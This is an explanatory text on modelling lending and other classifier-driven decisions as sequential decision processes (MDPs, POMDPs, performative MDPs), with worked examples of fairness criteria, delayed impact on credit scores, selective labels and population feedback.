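# Modelling a deployed classifier and the people it judges as a sequential decision process

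## How a deployed classifier and its population form a loop

A classifier is a model that maps a person's features to a score or a yes/no prediction. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and police forces use them to choose where to patrol. The organisation that acts on the output, called the decision-maker, changes people's circumstances. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay. The same people may apply again later, and their records go into the data for the next classifier. Researchers model this loop as a sequential decision process, in which the decision-maker acts, the population's state changes, and the decision-maker observes part of the result. The same kind of model underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose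 actions over time to maximise total reward.

### A bank and two groups of applicants

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean et al., 2018) describes a lending example that researchers still use. A bank knows each applicant's credit score, and a higher score means a higher probability of repaying. The bank lends to everyone whose score reaches a threshold. A repaid loan earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's score, while a default costs the bank money and lowers the score. The next year, the bank uses these changed scores to decide whether to lend to the same people again.

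Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £1,000 and a default costs it £4,000. Lending to someone who repays with probability p brings in 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. In general, if a repaid loan earns u₊ and a default loses u₋, the bank breaks even at a repayment probability of u₋/(u₊ + u₋). *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for a decision-maker that also attaches costs to refusals. The break-even point in that rule depends only on the costs, not on how many applicants have each score.

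The borrower has a break-even point too. If repaying adds 10 points to a credit score and defaulting takes away 20, a loan raises the expected score whenever p is above two thirds. Applicants with p between two thirds and 0.8 would, on average, gain from loans that lose the bank money.

Two rates describe how well a threshold sorts people. The true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the bank accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that it accepts. Suppose 1,000 people apply from group A, of whom 800 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 500 would repay. The bank accepts 700 people from A, of whom 640 repay, and 450 from B, of whom 400 repay. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 30% in A (60 of 200) and 10% in B (50 of 500).

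Whether this bank treats the groups fairly depends on the criterion. Equal selection rates, also called demographic parity, requires the bank to accept the same share of each group:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid A) = P(\text{accept} \mid B)$$

Equal opportunity requires it to accept the same share of the qualified people in each group, where qualified means that the person would repay if accepted:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{qualified}, A) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{qualified}, B)$$

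The bank above satisfies equal opportunity but violates equal selection rates, because it accepts 70% of A and 45% of B. Satisfying such a criterion exactly often requires a separate threshold for each group, which Liu and colleagues note may face legal challenges. Both definitions apply to a single round of decisions and do not include the scores people will have a year later.

### The loop as a Markov decision process

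The state is everything about the people and the system that affects what happens next. In each round the decision-maker takes an action, collects a reward (a number it tries to make large, such as profit) and finds itself in a new state. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the rule that turns what the decision-maker observes into an action; the bank's threshold is one. Together these make a Markov decision process, or MDP, which researchers write as a tuple:

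$$\langle S, A, P_0, T, R, \gamma \rangle$$

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P₀ the distribution of starting states, T the transition function, R the reward function and γ a discount factor, explained below.

"Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only through what the state records. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a modeller can always satisfy this assumption by putting the whole history into the state, although the state may then be too large to work with. If people react differently to a second refusal than to a first, the bank's modeller only has to add last year's decision to the state.

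The horizon is the number of rounds over which the decision-maker adds up reward. When there is no natural last round, each later reward usually counts for less, by a factor of γ per round:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets the discount factor γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each round. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so a bank that decides once a year and sets γ to 0.9 looks about ten years ahead. When γ is zero, the policy is myopic, meaning that it maximises only the current round's reward.

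A best policy picks, in every state, the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, give the standard equation for the value of a state under such a policy:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

Applying the equation to the bank can reverse a lending decision. Suppose an applicant repays with probability 0.75, and a loan to them loses £250 on average. Repaying permanently raises their repayment probability to 0.9, where each yearly loan earns £500 on average, while defaulting permanently drops it to a level at which the bank never lends. With γ at 0.9, an applicant at the higher level is worth 500/(1 − 0.9) = £5,000. The first loan is therefore worth −250 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 5,000 = £3,125, and refusing is worth nothing. A myopic bank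 refuses this applicant and a bank with any γ above 0.4 lends, though both could be using the same classifier with the same accuracy.

So far the bank has known the state. Real lenders see a score and some paperwork, and whether the applicant would repay stays hidden at the moment of decision. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, covers this by adding a set of possible observations Ω and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation given the new state and the action just taken:

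$$\langle S, A, P_0, T, R, \gamma, \Omega, O \rangle$$

An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the full state. The table maps each element to the bank.

| Element | Symbol | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| State | s | Each applicant's group, credit score and hidden qualification |
| Starting distribution | P₀ | Scores and qualifications in both groups on the day of deployment |
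| Action | a | Lend or refuse; in some models, this year's threshold |
| Transition function | T | Chances that score and qualification rise or fall after a repaid loan, a default or a refusal |
| Reward | R | £1,000 for a repaid loan, −£4,000 for a default, zero for a refusal |
| Policy | π | Lend at or above a threshold, perhaps a different one for each group |
| Horizon and discount factor | H, γ | How many years of profit count, and how much less a later year counts |
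| Observation | o | Group and score, and after a loan, whether the borrower repaid |
| Observation function | O | How closely the score tracks qualification; no repayment record after a refusal |

Published models fill in these rows differently. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the state with income levels. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) includes in the state a hidden yes/no qualification that generates the visible score, which makes the lender's problem a POMDP. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) defines the state as the visible features and the group, and treats repayment as a random outcome whose probability depends on them. This is formally an MDP, but the bank still learns nothing about repayment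 when it refuses someone. Whether a paper calls its model an MDP or a POMDP therefore depends partly on where the model puts qualification, and it is more informative to check what the decision-maker observes.

### Why a held-out test set falls short

Developers normally judge a classifier by counting its errors, overall and for each group, on historical data set aside for testing. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, which announced a Google simulation toolkit, gave two reasons why this does not work well for a lender.

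One problem is that the bank's files show who repaid only among the people to whom it lent, a gap that researchers call selective labels. In the example above, 160 people in group A and 100 in group B would have repaid but got no loan. The files don't distinguish them from refused applicants who would have defaulted, so the bank cannot calculate either group's true positive rate. Restricting the calculation to accepted applicants is worse, because Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the equal-opportunity gap between groups is then always zero. Everyone in that sample got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in each group, however badly the policy treats one of them.

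Srinivasan's other reason would apply even if the bank had perfect records. The bank's decisions change the scores it later receives as inputs, and a test set is sampled before that change. *FairSense*, a 2025 work on long-term fairness, describes the typical worry: a lender can satisfy equal selection rates on the day of deployment and become unfair later, as defaults lower scores in the group that started lower. In policing, the records can change even if behaviour does not. Gohar and colleagues recount a 2018 analysis in which sending more officers to an area produced more reported incidents there, which then justified further patrols.

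The error can be large enough to reverse a choice between policies. Valdrighi and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper on delayed costs, start with a set of policies fitted to the old data. Each one minimises (1 − λ) times the bank's loss plus λ times a measure of unfairness, for some weight λ between 0 and 1. On the old data, no policy in the set can be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. The paper then evaluates each policy on the population it produces. For some of the policies, there is now an alternative with a higher fairness weight that is at least as good for both the bank and the applicants and strictly better for one of them.

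They also show that every fairness weight below some positive level loses in this way if two conditions hold. Unfairness must be defined as the burden on the worse-off group, and accepting a disadvantaged applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point must leave that person less costly to the bank next time than a refusal would. On FICO credit-score data, small fairness weights did lose when the bank's costs came only from the loans it made.

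These results depend on an assumed rule for how scores change, adapted from Liu and colleagues, so they describe possible outcomes for a lender rather than observed ones. If the bank's loss counts classification errors, it can fall because applicants have become less likely to repay, since an applicant who will almost certainly default is easy to classify correctly. A fall in a decision-maker's loss after deployment is therefore weak evidence that the people it judges are better off.

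Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that introducing individual predictions also changes an organisation's workflows and how its staff assess cases, so evaluation should treat the system as an intervention. In the model used here, the state should therefore also include the loan officers.

### Simpler models as special cases

Several familiar problems are MDPs with a part removed, and it helps to know which part.

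Ordinary classification is the special case in which the past has no effect on the future. The next applicant comes from the same distribution whatever the bank did before, so the transition function reduces to T(s, a, s′) = p(s′). The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) states this condition formally and notes that it is stronger than the Markov property, which still lets the next state depend on the last state and action. Under this condition, a held-out test set is the right way to evaluate the classifier, provided that it has outcomes for everyone. If the bank also knows the repayment probabilities, the myopic policy is the best one for any discount factor, because no decision affects later profit.

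A contextual bandit keeps that unchanging stream of applicants but removes the ready-made labels, so the decision-maker learns what an action is worth only by trying it. Lending to an unfamiliar sort of applicant then has some value as an experiment, since the result improves later decisions about similar people. The bank's decisions change its beliefs but not its applicants. In Gazi and colleagues' side-by-side diagrams, the bandit differs from the full decision process only in lacking an arrow from the action to the next state. Zhang and colleagues observed in 2020 that many studies of fairness in sequential decisions, including bandit studies, assumed that decisions do not affect the population. Such studies can address how to learn quickly and fairly without addressing delayed harm.

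Liu and colleagues restored the missing arrow for a single round. In their one-step feedback model the bank sets its thresholds, loans succeed or fail, scores move once, and the analysis stops. If q(x) is the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the probability that the bank lends at that score and ρ(x) the probability of repayment, the change in the group's average score is

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x q(x)\, \tau(x)\, \big[ c_+ \rho(x) + c_- (1 - \rho(x)) \big]$$

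where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, the penalty for defaulting. Refused applicants keep their scores. With the invented figures from earlier, a loan to someone who repays with probability 0.6 changes their score by 10 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.4 = −2 points on average. A bank that lowers group B's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 in order to equalise selection rates lets in two sorts of people: those above two thirds, whose scores rise on average, and those below it, whose scores fall. Whether the newcomers as a whole gain or lose depends on how many of them stand on each side of that line, and how far from it.

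The 2018 paper showed that requiring equal selection rates or equal opportunity can raise, lower or not change the disadvantaged group's average score, depending on the score distributions and the costs. It justified modelling a single round on practical grounds. A designer usually knows when the system will next be reviewed, and over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank. Srinivasan's toolkit has since repeated the step many times, and Zhang and colleagues have analysed the long-term effects of repeated decisions.

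A different simplification keeps the feedback but leaves out the steps by which it happens. Researchers call a model performative when deploying it changes the distribution of the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes this with a distribution map, which assigns to each deployed model the distribution that results. The map is convenient for evaluating a policy on the population it creates, as the November 2026 analysis of fairness weights does. A modeller still needs the transition function to study how the population reached that state.

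### Describing a classifier and training one

Papers that use a Markov decision process (MDP) often don't train their decision rule by reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning is built on MDPs. The MDP describes the situation, and the policy in it can come from any method. For example, a bank could fit a logistic regression to last year's repayments and approve applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above a threshold.

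Zhang and colleagues use the loop only as a description. Their bank is myopic, meaning that in each round it picks the thresholds that maximise that round's expected profit, subject to a fairness criterion, without considering later rounds. They use the POMDP to track each group's qualification rate, the share of its members who are qualified, as the bank repeats these decisions.

In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) use nearly the same ingredients (a qualification state, a yes/no decision, a transition probability and a reward) to train a policy. They use proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that penalises large changes from the previous version of the policy. Their objective is the total reward over the whole process, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between groups in their members' expected gain in qualification.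 The resulting policy may give up profit now for a better-qualified population later, which the myopic bank does only by chance.

A decision-maker that knew the transition and reward functions could compute such a policy directly. Nashed and colleagues call this planning, and reserve the term reinforcement learning for cases where either function is unknown and the agent must learn by acting. For a bank, learning by acting means making loans it expects to go bad, which harms the borrowers as well as the bank. Gazi and colleagues note that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came where an algorithm could practise at length, in the real setting or a faithful simulator, and where the setting changed little afterwards. Systems that act on people rarely meet either condition.

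## Choosing the state, the action and the length of a round

To plan for the bank or train a policy for it, a modeller first has to decide whether the state describes one applicant, a group or the whole population. The bank's action can be a single decision, a batch of decisions, a threshold or an entire classifier. Published models differ on both choices, and these choices limit which questions a model can be used to answer, regardless of the probabilities estimated later.

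### One lender at three levels

| | One applicant | Two groups | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Group and repayment record | Qualification rates of A and B | Share of people with each combination of score, qualification and group |
| Action | Lend or refuse | One threshold per group | A classifier |
| Can answer | Can one refusal lead to more refusals? | Does the gap between the groups shrink? | Do scores stop predicting repayment? |
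| Cannot answer | How do other people's changes affect this applicant? | What happens to people after a third refusal? | Do the same people stay at the bottom? |

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) builds the single-applicant version. The bank estimates the applicant's unknown probability of repaying from α, which goes up by one after each repaid loan, and β, which goes up by one after each default. The average estimate is α/(α + β). A refusal adds a fixed amount τ to β, because an applicant without a loan may borrow elsewhere at a higher price and end up poorer.

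With α = 9, β = 2 and τ = 1, the estimate is 82%, just above the 80% at which the bank in the running example breaks even. One refusal, even a mistaken one, lowers the estimate to 9/12, or 75%. A myopic bank then refuses the applicant every year from then on, and each refusal lowers the estimate further.

The two-group version follows qualification rates, as Zhang and colleagues do. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 applicants from group B would repay, and the bank accepts 400 of them along with 50 people who would default. Suppose that qualified people stay qualified with probability 0.9 after a loan and 0.8 after a refusal, and that unqualified people become qualified with probability 0.4 after a loan and 0.2 after a refusal. Next year's number of qualified people is then

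$$400 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.4 + 450 \times 0.2 = 550$$

and the qualification rate rises from 50% to 55%. One number per group is enough here because Zhang and colleagues assume that scores among a group's qualified members always have the same distribution, and likewise among its unqualified members. The rate then determines the distribution of all the group's scores. If applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, the assumption fails and the rate no longer describes the group.

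A model of the whole population can represent that kind of change. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) uses the joint distribution of features, outcomes and groups as the state and the classifier itself as the action. With 20 score bands, two outcomes and two groups, the state consists of 80 population shares. If the bank uses ten features with five values each instead of one score, the state consists of about 39 million shares. Yin and colleagues assume that the decision-maker observes the whole distribution. To handle its size, their proofs assume that transitions and rewards are linear in a limited number of features of the state and action.

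Some populations need a much smaller state. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the people within each group stay the same and only the groups' shares of the population change, in response to how accurate the classifier is for each group. This model suits a service that people join or leave better than it suits a lender, whose loans change the borrowers.

A round can also cover a batch of applicants, rather than a single applicant or the whole population. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) lists every applicant who arrives in a round, with their features, group and loan size, and the lender approves or refuses each one. A modeller needs a batch to express a limit on total lending, or a fairness criterion that compares acceptance rates within the round. The number of possible actions doubles with each added applicant and passes a million at 20, so in practice the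 policy has to score applicants one at a time.

### Reading one person as a population

Zhang and colleagues write that their model describes either one randomly chosen person going through repeated decisions or the average of a population in which everyone does. Lear and Zhang give their own model the same two readings. The equation behind this, which Wen and colleagues write in matrix form, carries the distribution of people over states from one round to the next:

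$$D_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s D_t(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s,a,s')$$

The equation can describe either one person drawn at random, with D as a probability, or a large population, with D as a share. For example, if a random applicant has a 30% chance of being qualified in year five, the expected share of qualified applicants that year is also 30%.

The two readings agree as long as what happens to one person does not depend on anyone else. But suppose the bank has money for 100 loans and 200 people reach the threshold. Each person's chance of a loan is now one half, and it falls if more people improve their scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that change what they predict, describes the same problem in schools that use predictions to direct help to students at risk of not graduating. In an idealised model,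 the help each student gets depends only on that student's own risk score, but when a school has a fixed budget, helping one student leaves less for the others.

A bank that resets its thresholds each year according to the groups' qualification rates also makes its applicants' outcomes depend on one another. In a large population the rates move almost predictably, so the modeller can calculate the rates and thresholds first and then follow one person through them. With a few hundred applicants, chance can push the thresholds onto a different path, which the calculation for an average person may miss.

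Population shares also leave out individual histories. A qualification rate that stays at 50% could mean that everyone moves in and out of qualification, or that the same half of the group never gets a loan. A regulator who cares about the difference needs a model that tracks each person over time.

### What the state has to remember

All of these models rely on the Markov property, which in symbols is

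$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose the bank's state contains only the score, but 80% of people apply again after a first refusal and only 40% after a later one. Under a lenient policy, 90% of refused applicants are being refused for the first time, so 76% of all refused applicants apply again. Under a strict policy, only half are being refused for the first time, and the rate falls to 60%. The rate changes even though people with the same history behave as before, because the state groups together people with different histories and the policy determines the mix. A model fitted to data from the lenient policy would therefore overestimate how many people apply again under the strict one.

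Adding the number of past refusals to the state fixes this. With 20 score bands and two groups, the bank had 40 states. Recording past refusals as zero, one, or two or more raises this to 120. The number of states grows quickly as the state includes more history. If it includes the result of each of the last five years (refused, repaid or defaulted), there are 3⁵ = 243 possible histories and 9,720 states. Each state allows two actions, so 100,000 records would provide an average of about five for each combination of state and action, and far fewer for the rare ones.

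Counting how often each result occurred, and ignoring the order, leaves 21 possible histories and 840 states. Wen and colleagues' α and β are a summary of this kind. The reduction depends on the further assumption that a default five years ago matters as much as one last year. A modeller can check this in the data by comparing people who had the same results in a different order.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) does not make the assumption. It lets the data in each round depend in any way on the entire sequence of models deployed so far. It analyses whether a sequence of retrained models is stable, but a bank that wants to forecast the effect of a particular policy still has to specify what people remember.

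### When people respond to the policy itself

In an ordinary MDP, what the policy would have done in another state doesn't affect what happens next. Some human reactions break this rule. An applicant who gets a loan with a score of 700 has more reason to protect that score if the bank has announced a threshold of 690 than if it has announced one of 600. The state and the action are the same in both cases, but next year's score may differ.

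Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the transition and reward functions depend on the policy π:

$$M(\pi) = \langle S, A, P_\pi, r_\pi, \rho \rangle$$

Here ρ is the distribution of starting states. The result is a performative MDP, which is in effect a collection of MDPs, one for each policy.

Their smallest example has one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, then a pays ½ − εθ and b pays ½ + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. The average reward per round is

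$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\theta(1 - 2\theta)$$

which is largest at θ = ¼. At that point b pays more than a, so a learner that compares the two actions chooses b more often, and by doing so destroys the extra reward. It ends up always choosing b. That policy is stable, in the sense that no other does better under the rewards it produces, but it earns less than the mixture.

Learners that estimate a value for each action have a general weakness. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recounts, that such learners cannot converge to a policy that stops being the best choice once they adopt it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier extensions of Mandal and colleagues' framework all searched for stable policies rather than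 the best one.

The example becomes an ordinary decision problem if θ itself is the action, since each θ has one fixed average reward. The same change works for the bank with the announced threshold. If the action is this year's threshold, people's response to it is part of the ordinary transition function. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe performative prediction as an MDP whose actions are the models an institution could deploy. The drawback is that the bank learns more slowly from experience, because it makes thousands of individual decisions a year but may set only one threshold.

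Palit and colleagues argue that lending needs the performative form and that a larger state cannot replace it. In their model, approvals encourage a group to apply for more loans and sustained refusals discourage it. They argue that adding each group's application rate to the state would not solve the problem, because the lender does not observe this rate. The result would be a POMDP that standard algorithms for discounted reward cannot handle. A group may also stop applying altogether and produce no data. They argue that two policies that agree in every state the lender has visited could then still lead to different paths of wealth, so the state would have to contain the policy itself.

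Their equations do not support this last step. The next application rate depends on the current rate, the current state and the probability of approval in that state. Two policies with the same approval probabilities in every visited state therefore lead to the same distribution of application rates and wealth. The argument would work if people reacted to what the policy would do in cases that have not come up, as they can with an announced threshold.

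The application rate need not be hidden either. In the simulator that Palit and colleagues built, it depends on a group's mean wealth relative to the population's and on a sum over past approvals, in which older approvals count for less. The weights decay exponentially, so the lender can update the sum without keeping the full history:

$$E_{t+1} = e^{-\beta\Delta}(E_t + n_t)$$

Here nₜ is the number of approvals in the round, Δ the length of the round and β the rate of decay (unrelated to the β used to count defaults). In the simulator β is 2 and a round lasts half a time unit, so an approval keeps about 37% of its weight from one round to the next. The lender knows its own approvals. It also sees repayments, and wealth changes only when a borrower repays, so the lender can track mean wealth if it knows the starting figure. It could then work out the application rate from two extra numbers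 per group. Giving these numbers to an ordinary learner would fairly test how much the performative form adds.

A real lender has less information. People may stop applying because another bank refused a neighbour, or because of a rumour, and neither appears in the lender's files. The added variable is then hidden. The modeller can use a POMDP and assume how trust in the lender rises and falls, or use a performative MDP and assume how each policy changes the transitions. Neither model provides data on people who have stopped applying.

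What the state should include also depends on how much people know about the policy. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most settings to assume that people respond to a model's exact parameters, since institutions usually keep these private. People are more likely to respond to a few broad facts, such as how many applicants like them got a loan last year. If so, the modeller can add those facts to the state and leave out the parameters.

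### How long a round lasts

A bank receives loan applications every day, but a loan may last three years and the bank may retrain its classifier once a year. If a round is one year, the outcome of a three-year loan arrives three rounds after the decision. The state must then record whether each person has a loan outstanding and how old it is, which increases the number of states from 40 to 160. Three-year rounds avoid this, but they cannot show what happens to someone who applies twice within a round. The discount factor must also change with the length of the round, so 0.9 per year becomes about 0.73 per three-year round or 0.991 per month.

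Delay also affects retraining. A bank that retrains every year on completed three-year loans learns from people whom a much older classifier selected. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, a lender can see new applicants' features soon after deployment but may have to wait several years to see how many default.

People take time to react as well. Kehrenberg and colleagues contrast drivers, whose traffic settles within hours of a navigation system recommending new routes, with loan applicants, who may take years to learn how a new model works. Mandal and colleagues' basic model assumes that the new transition and reward functions apply as soon as the decision-maker adopts a policy. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, give a simple rule for a gradual response, in which the population moves a fraction δ of the way in each round:

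$$d_t = (1-\delta)\, d_{t-1} + \delta\, \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$$

Here dₜ is the distribution of people in round t, θₜ now stands for the deployed classifier, and 𝒟(θₜ) is the distribution that would result if the bank kept that classifier indefinitely. If δ is 0.3 per year, a bank that checks after one year sees 30% of the eventual change, and after five years it sees 83%. Leaving the remaining memory out of the model would therefore cause little error with five-year rounds, but with one-year rounds it would make the first evaluation badly misleading.

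In another example, groups react at different speeds. The first group responds to the current classifier, the second to last round's, and so on. In the next round, each group after the first will have the distribution that the group ahead of it has now. The groups' separate current distributions therefore form a Markov state, but the distribution of the combined population does not.

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, added gradual reactions to performative MDPs by letting each round's transition and reward functions depend on the current policy and the previous round's functions. In their guarantees, the amount of data sufficient for each deployment grows with the cube of the number of states if everything else in the bound is held fixed. Adding a variable with three values triples the number of states,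 so it would multiply that amount by 27. This is an upper bound, and a particular lender may need much less data.

How often to retrain is a separate choice from the length of a round. In Palit and colleagues' simulator, the lender makes decisions for 200 rounds before updating its policy. Brown and colleagues compared retraining every round with waiting until the population had nearly settled. In their example with slow groups, both approaches took a similar number of rounds to settle, but waiting required fewer retrainings. If the bank keeps one classifier for a year while each round in the model lasts a day, the state has to include that classifier and the data collected since its last update.

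The modeller must also decide how many rounds to count. Valdrighi and colleagues add up reward over a fixed number of rounds and limit the gap between groups in each round. Yin and colleagues also use a fixed number of rounds but limit the total unfairness, so a policy may treat the groups less equally at first and make up for it later. A fixed horizon suits a bank that knows when it will replace its system, but it makes the best policy depend on the years remaining as well as on the applicant. The applicant described earlier, whose first loan loses £250 on average but who has a 75% chance of becoming worth £500 a year, is worth lending to in every year except the last.

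An infinite horizon with discounting, which Palit and colleagues use, removes this effect. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) aims instead at a fair stationary distribution, one that the process leaves unchanged from round to round. By that criterion alone, a policy that reaches the distribution in three years is no better than one that takes thirty, even though applicants wait much longer for fairness under the slower policy.

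### When only some decision-makers adopt a policy

The models so far have a single bank, but an applicant it refuses can try another. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2021) simulated a job market with 50 employers, only some of which followed a fairness rule. In each round, 1,250 new applicants each chose one employer, and each employer hired ten people. Applicants in group B had lower scores on average. Employers that ignored the rule hired the highest scorers. The others hired from group B in proportion to its share of the whole population or, in a second version, its share of their own applicants.

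When applicants chose employers at random, progress towards equal hiring rates was proportional to the number of employers that followed the rule. This changed when each group moved towards whichever kind of employer had accepted more of its members in the previous round. When group B made up a quarter of the population and employers matched population shares, the first 80% of employers to adopt the rule produced only about half of the possible progress. Members of group B moved to those employers, and the rest hired even fewer of them than before. When group B made up half the population, the first 80% produced no progress.

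Matching hires to the group shares among an employer's own applicants equalized hiring rates with fewer employers taking part. When group B was a quarter of the population, hiring rates across the market became equal once about 30% of employers had adopted this rule. But the market also became segregated, because group B stopped applying to employers that had not adopted it. Dai and colleagues do not present their market as realistic, so the percentages matter less than the finding that one employer's results depend on what the others do.

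A transition function estimated when a tenth of lenders follow a rule may therefore be wrong when half of them do. The state has to include the other lenders' policies and where each group applies. In the simulation, one probability per group is enough to describe where that group applies. If the other lenders retrain in response to this lender, no fixed transition function can describe them, and the model becomes a game between decision-makers.

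Outside observers can make the same mistake. When some employers followed the rule of matching population shares and others ignored it, applicants kept moving until each group's acceptance rate was the same at both kinds of employer. An auditor who compared only those rates could conclude that all the employers were behaving alike.

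## Writing down how people change after a decision

The transition function contains the modeller's claims about human behaviour, such as how a refusal affects someone's finances and who applies again. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, noted that early technical work on long-term fairness usually based these claims on assumptions alone. The assumptions matter because two plausible models of the same lender can lead to different conclusions about whether a fairness criterion helps the disadvantaged group.

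### Scores that move with the outcome of a loan

In Liu and colleagues' one-step model, a loan changes a borrower's score by an average of Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)), where ρ(x) is the probability of repayment at score x. In the paper's experiment, repaying adds 75 points (c₊ = 75) and defaulting subtracts 150 (c₋ = −150). The expected change is therefore 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150, which is positive only when ρ is above 2/3. The invented figures of +10 and −20 gave the same cut-off because it depends only on the ratio of the two changes. The bank's own cut-off is still 4/5, and it would be 10/11 if a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned.

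Liu and colleagues assume that the repayment probability above which the bank profits from a loan is higher than the one above which the borrower's score rises on average. A bank that only maximises profit then never lowers a group's average score, because everyone it accepts has an expected gain in score. The assumption could fail for a high-cost lender. If it charges so much that a repaid loan earns as much as a default loses, it profits on average from anyone whose repayment probability is above one half, including borrowers between one half and two thirds, whose scores fall on average.

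The outcome curve plots a group's average score change against the share of the group that the bank accepts. The bank accepts the borrowers with the highest scores first, so each additional borrower is less likely to repay than the one before. The curve therefore rises until the next borrower's repayment probability drops to two thirds, then falls. The table shows this calculation for an invented group B made up of five equal parts.

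| Share of B accepted | Repayment probability of the fifth just added | Average change in that fifth's scores | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 0.5 | −37.5 | +1.5 |
| 100% | 0.3 | −82.5 | −15.0 |

A profit-maximising bank with a cut-off of 4/5 accepts a fifth of B, and B's average rises by 10.5 points. Accepting between a fifth and half of B raises the average by more. Between 50% and about 82%, the average still rises, but by less than it would under the profit-maximising bank, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Above about 82%, the average falls, which they call active harm.

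Now suppose the bank must accept the same share of both groups, which are the same size. As before, the bank gains £1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses £4,000 when it isn't. In group A, 90% of people repay with probability 0.95, so the bank earns £750 on average from a loan to one of them. It loses £500 on average on each loan to B's second fifth and £1,000 on each loan to B's third fifth. The bank therefore raises the common rate to 40% but no further, because one more loan in each group would then lose £250 overall. B's average score rises by 12 points, the most it can.

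If we change only the group sizes, so that B is 18% of the population, each loan in B comes with more than four profitable loans in A. The bank raises the common rate to 90%, and B's average score falls by 6.75 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's preferred rate would lower its average score, equal selection rates do active harm whenever the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population.

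Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way, and it can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of B are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, while 60% of A repay with probability 0.85 and 40% with probability 0.75. The profit-maximising bank accepts everyone in B who would repay, but only 63% of those in A who would. If B is again 18% of the population, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to refuse more than a third of the people in B who would repay, which cuts lending from 30% of B to about 19%.

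Liu and colleagues tried these policies on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic people, whom they set at 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal selection rates made the bank lend so widely that the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity changed that average by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy lowered the average, because a stricter bank starts at a lower selection rate on the outcome curve, where extra lending does more good.

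The credit data supplied the distribution of scores and the repayment rates, but the researchers chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points. They also counted a default whenever someone fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, which is not the same as defaulting on the loan in the model. The experiment shows that harm can arise with realistic score distributions, but it doesn't measure how often.

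The model is most open to doubt in what it assumes about refusals. Liu and colleagues set their average effect on the score to zero, while noting that a refused credit inquiry can lower a score slightly. They also give a version with a separate effect Δ₋ for people the bank refuses, next to Δ₊ for those it accepts:

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x q(x)\,\big[\tau(x)\,\Delta_+(x) + (1-\tau(x))\,\Delta_-(x)\big]$$

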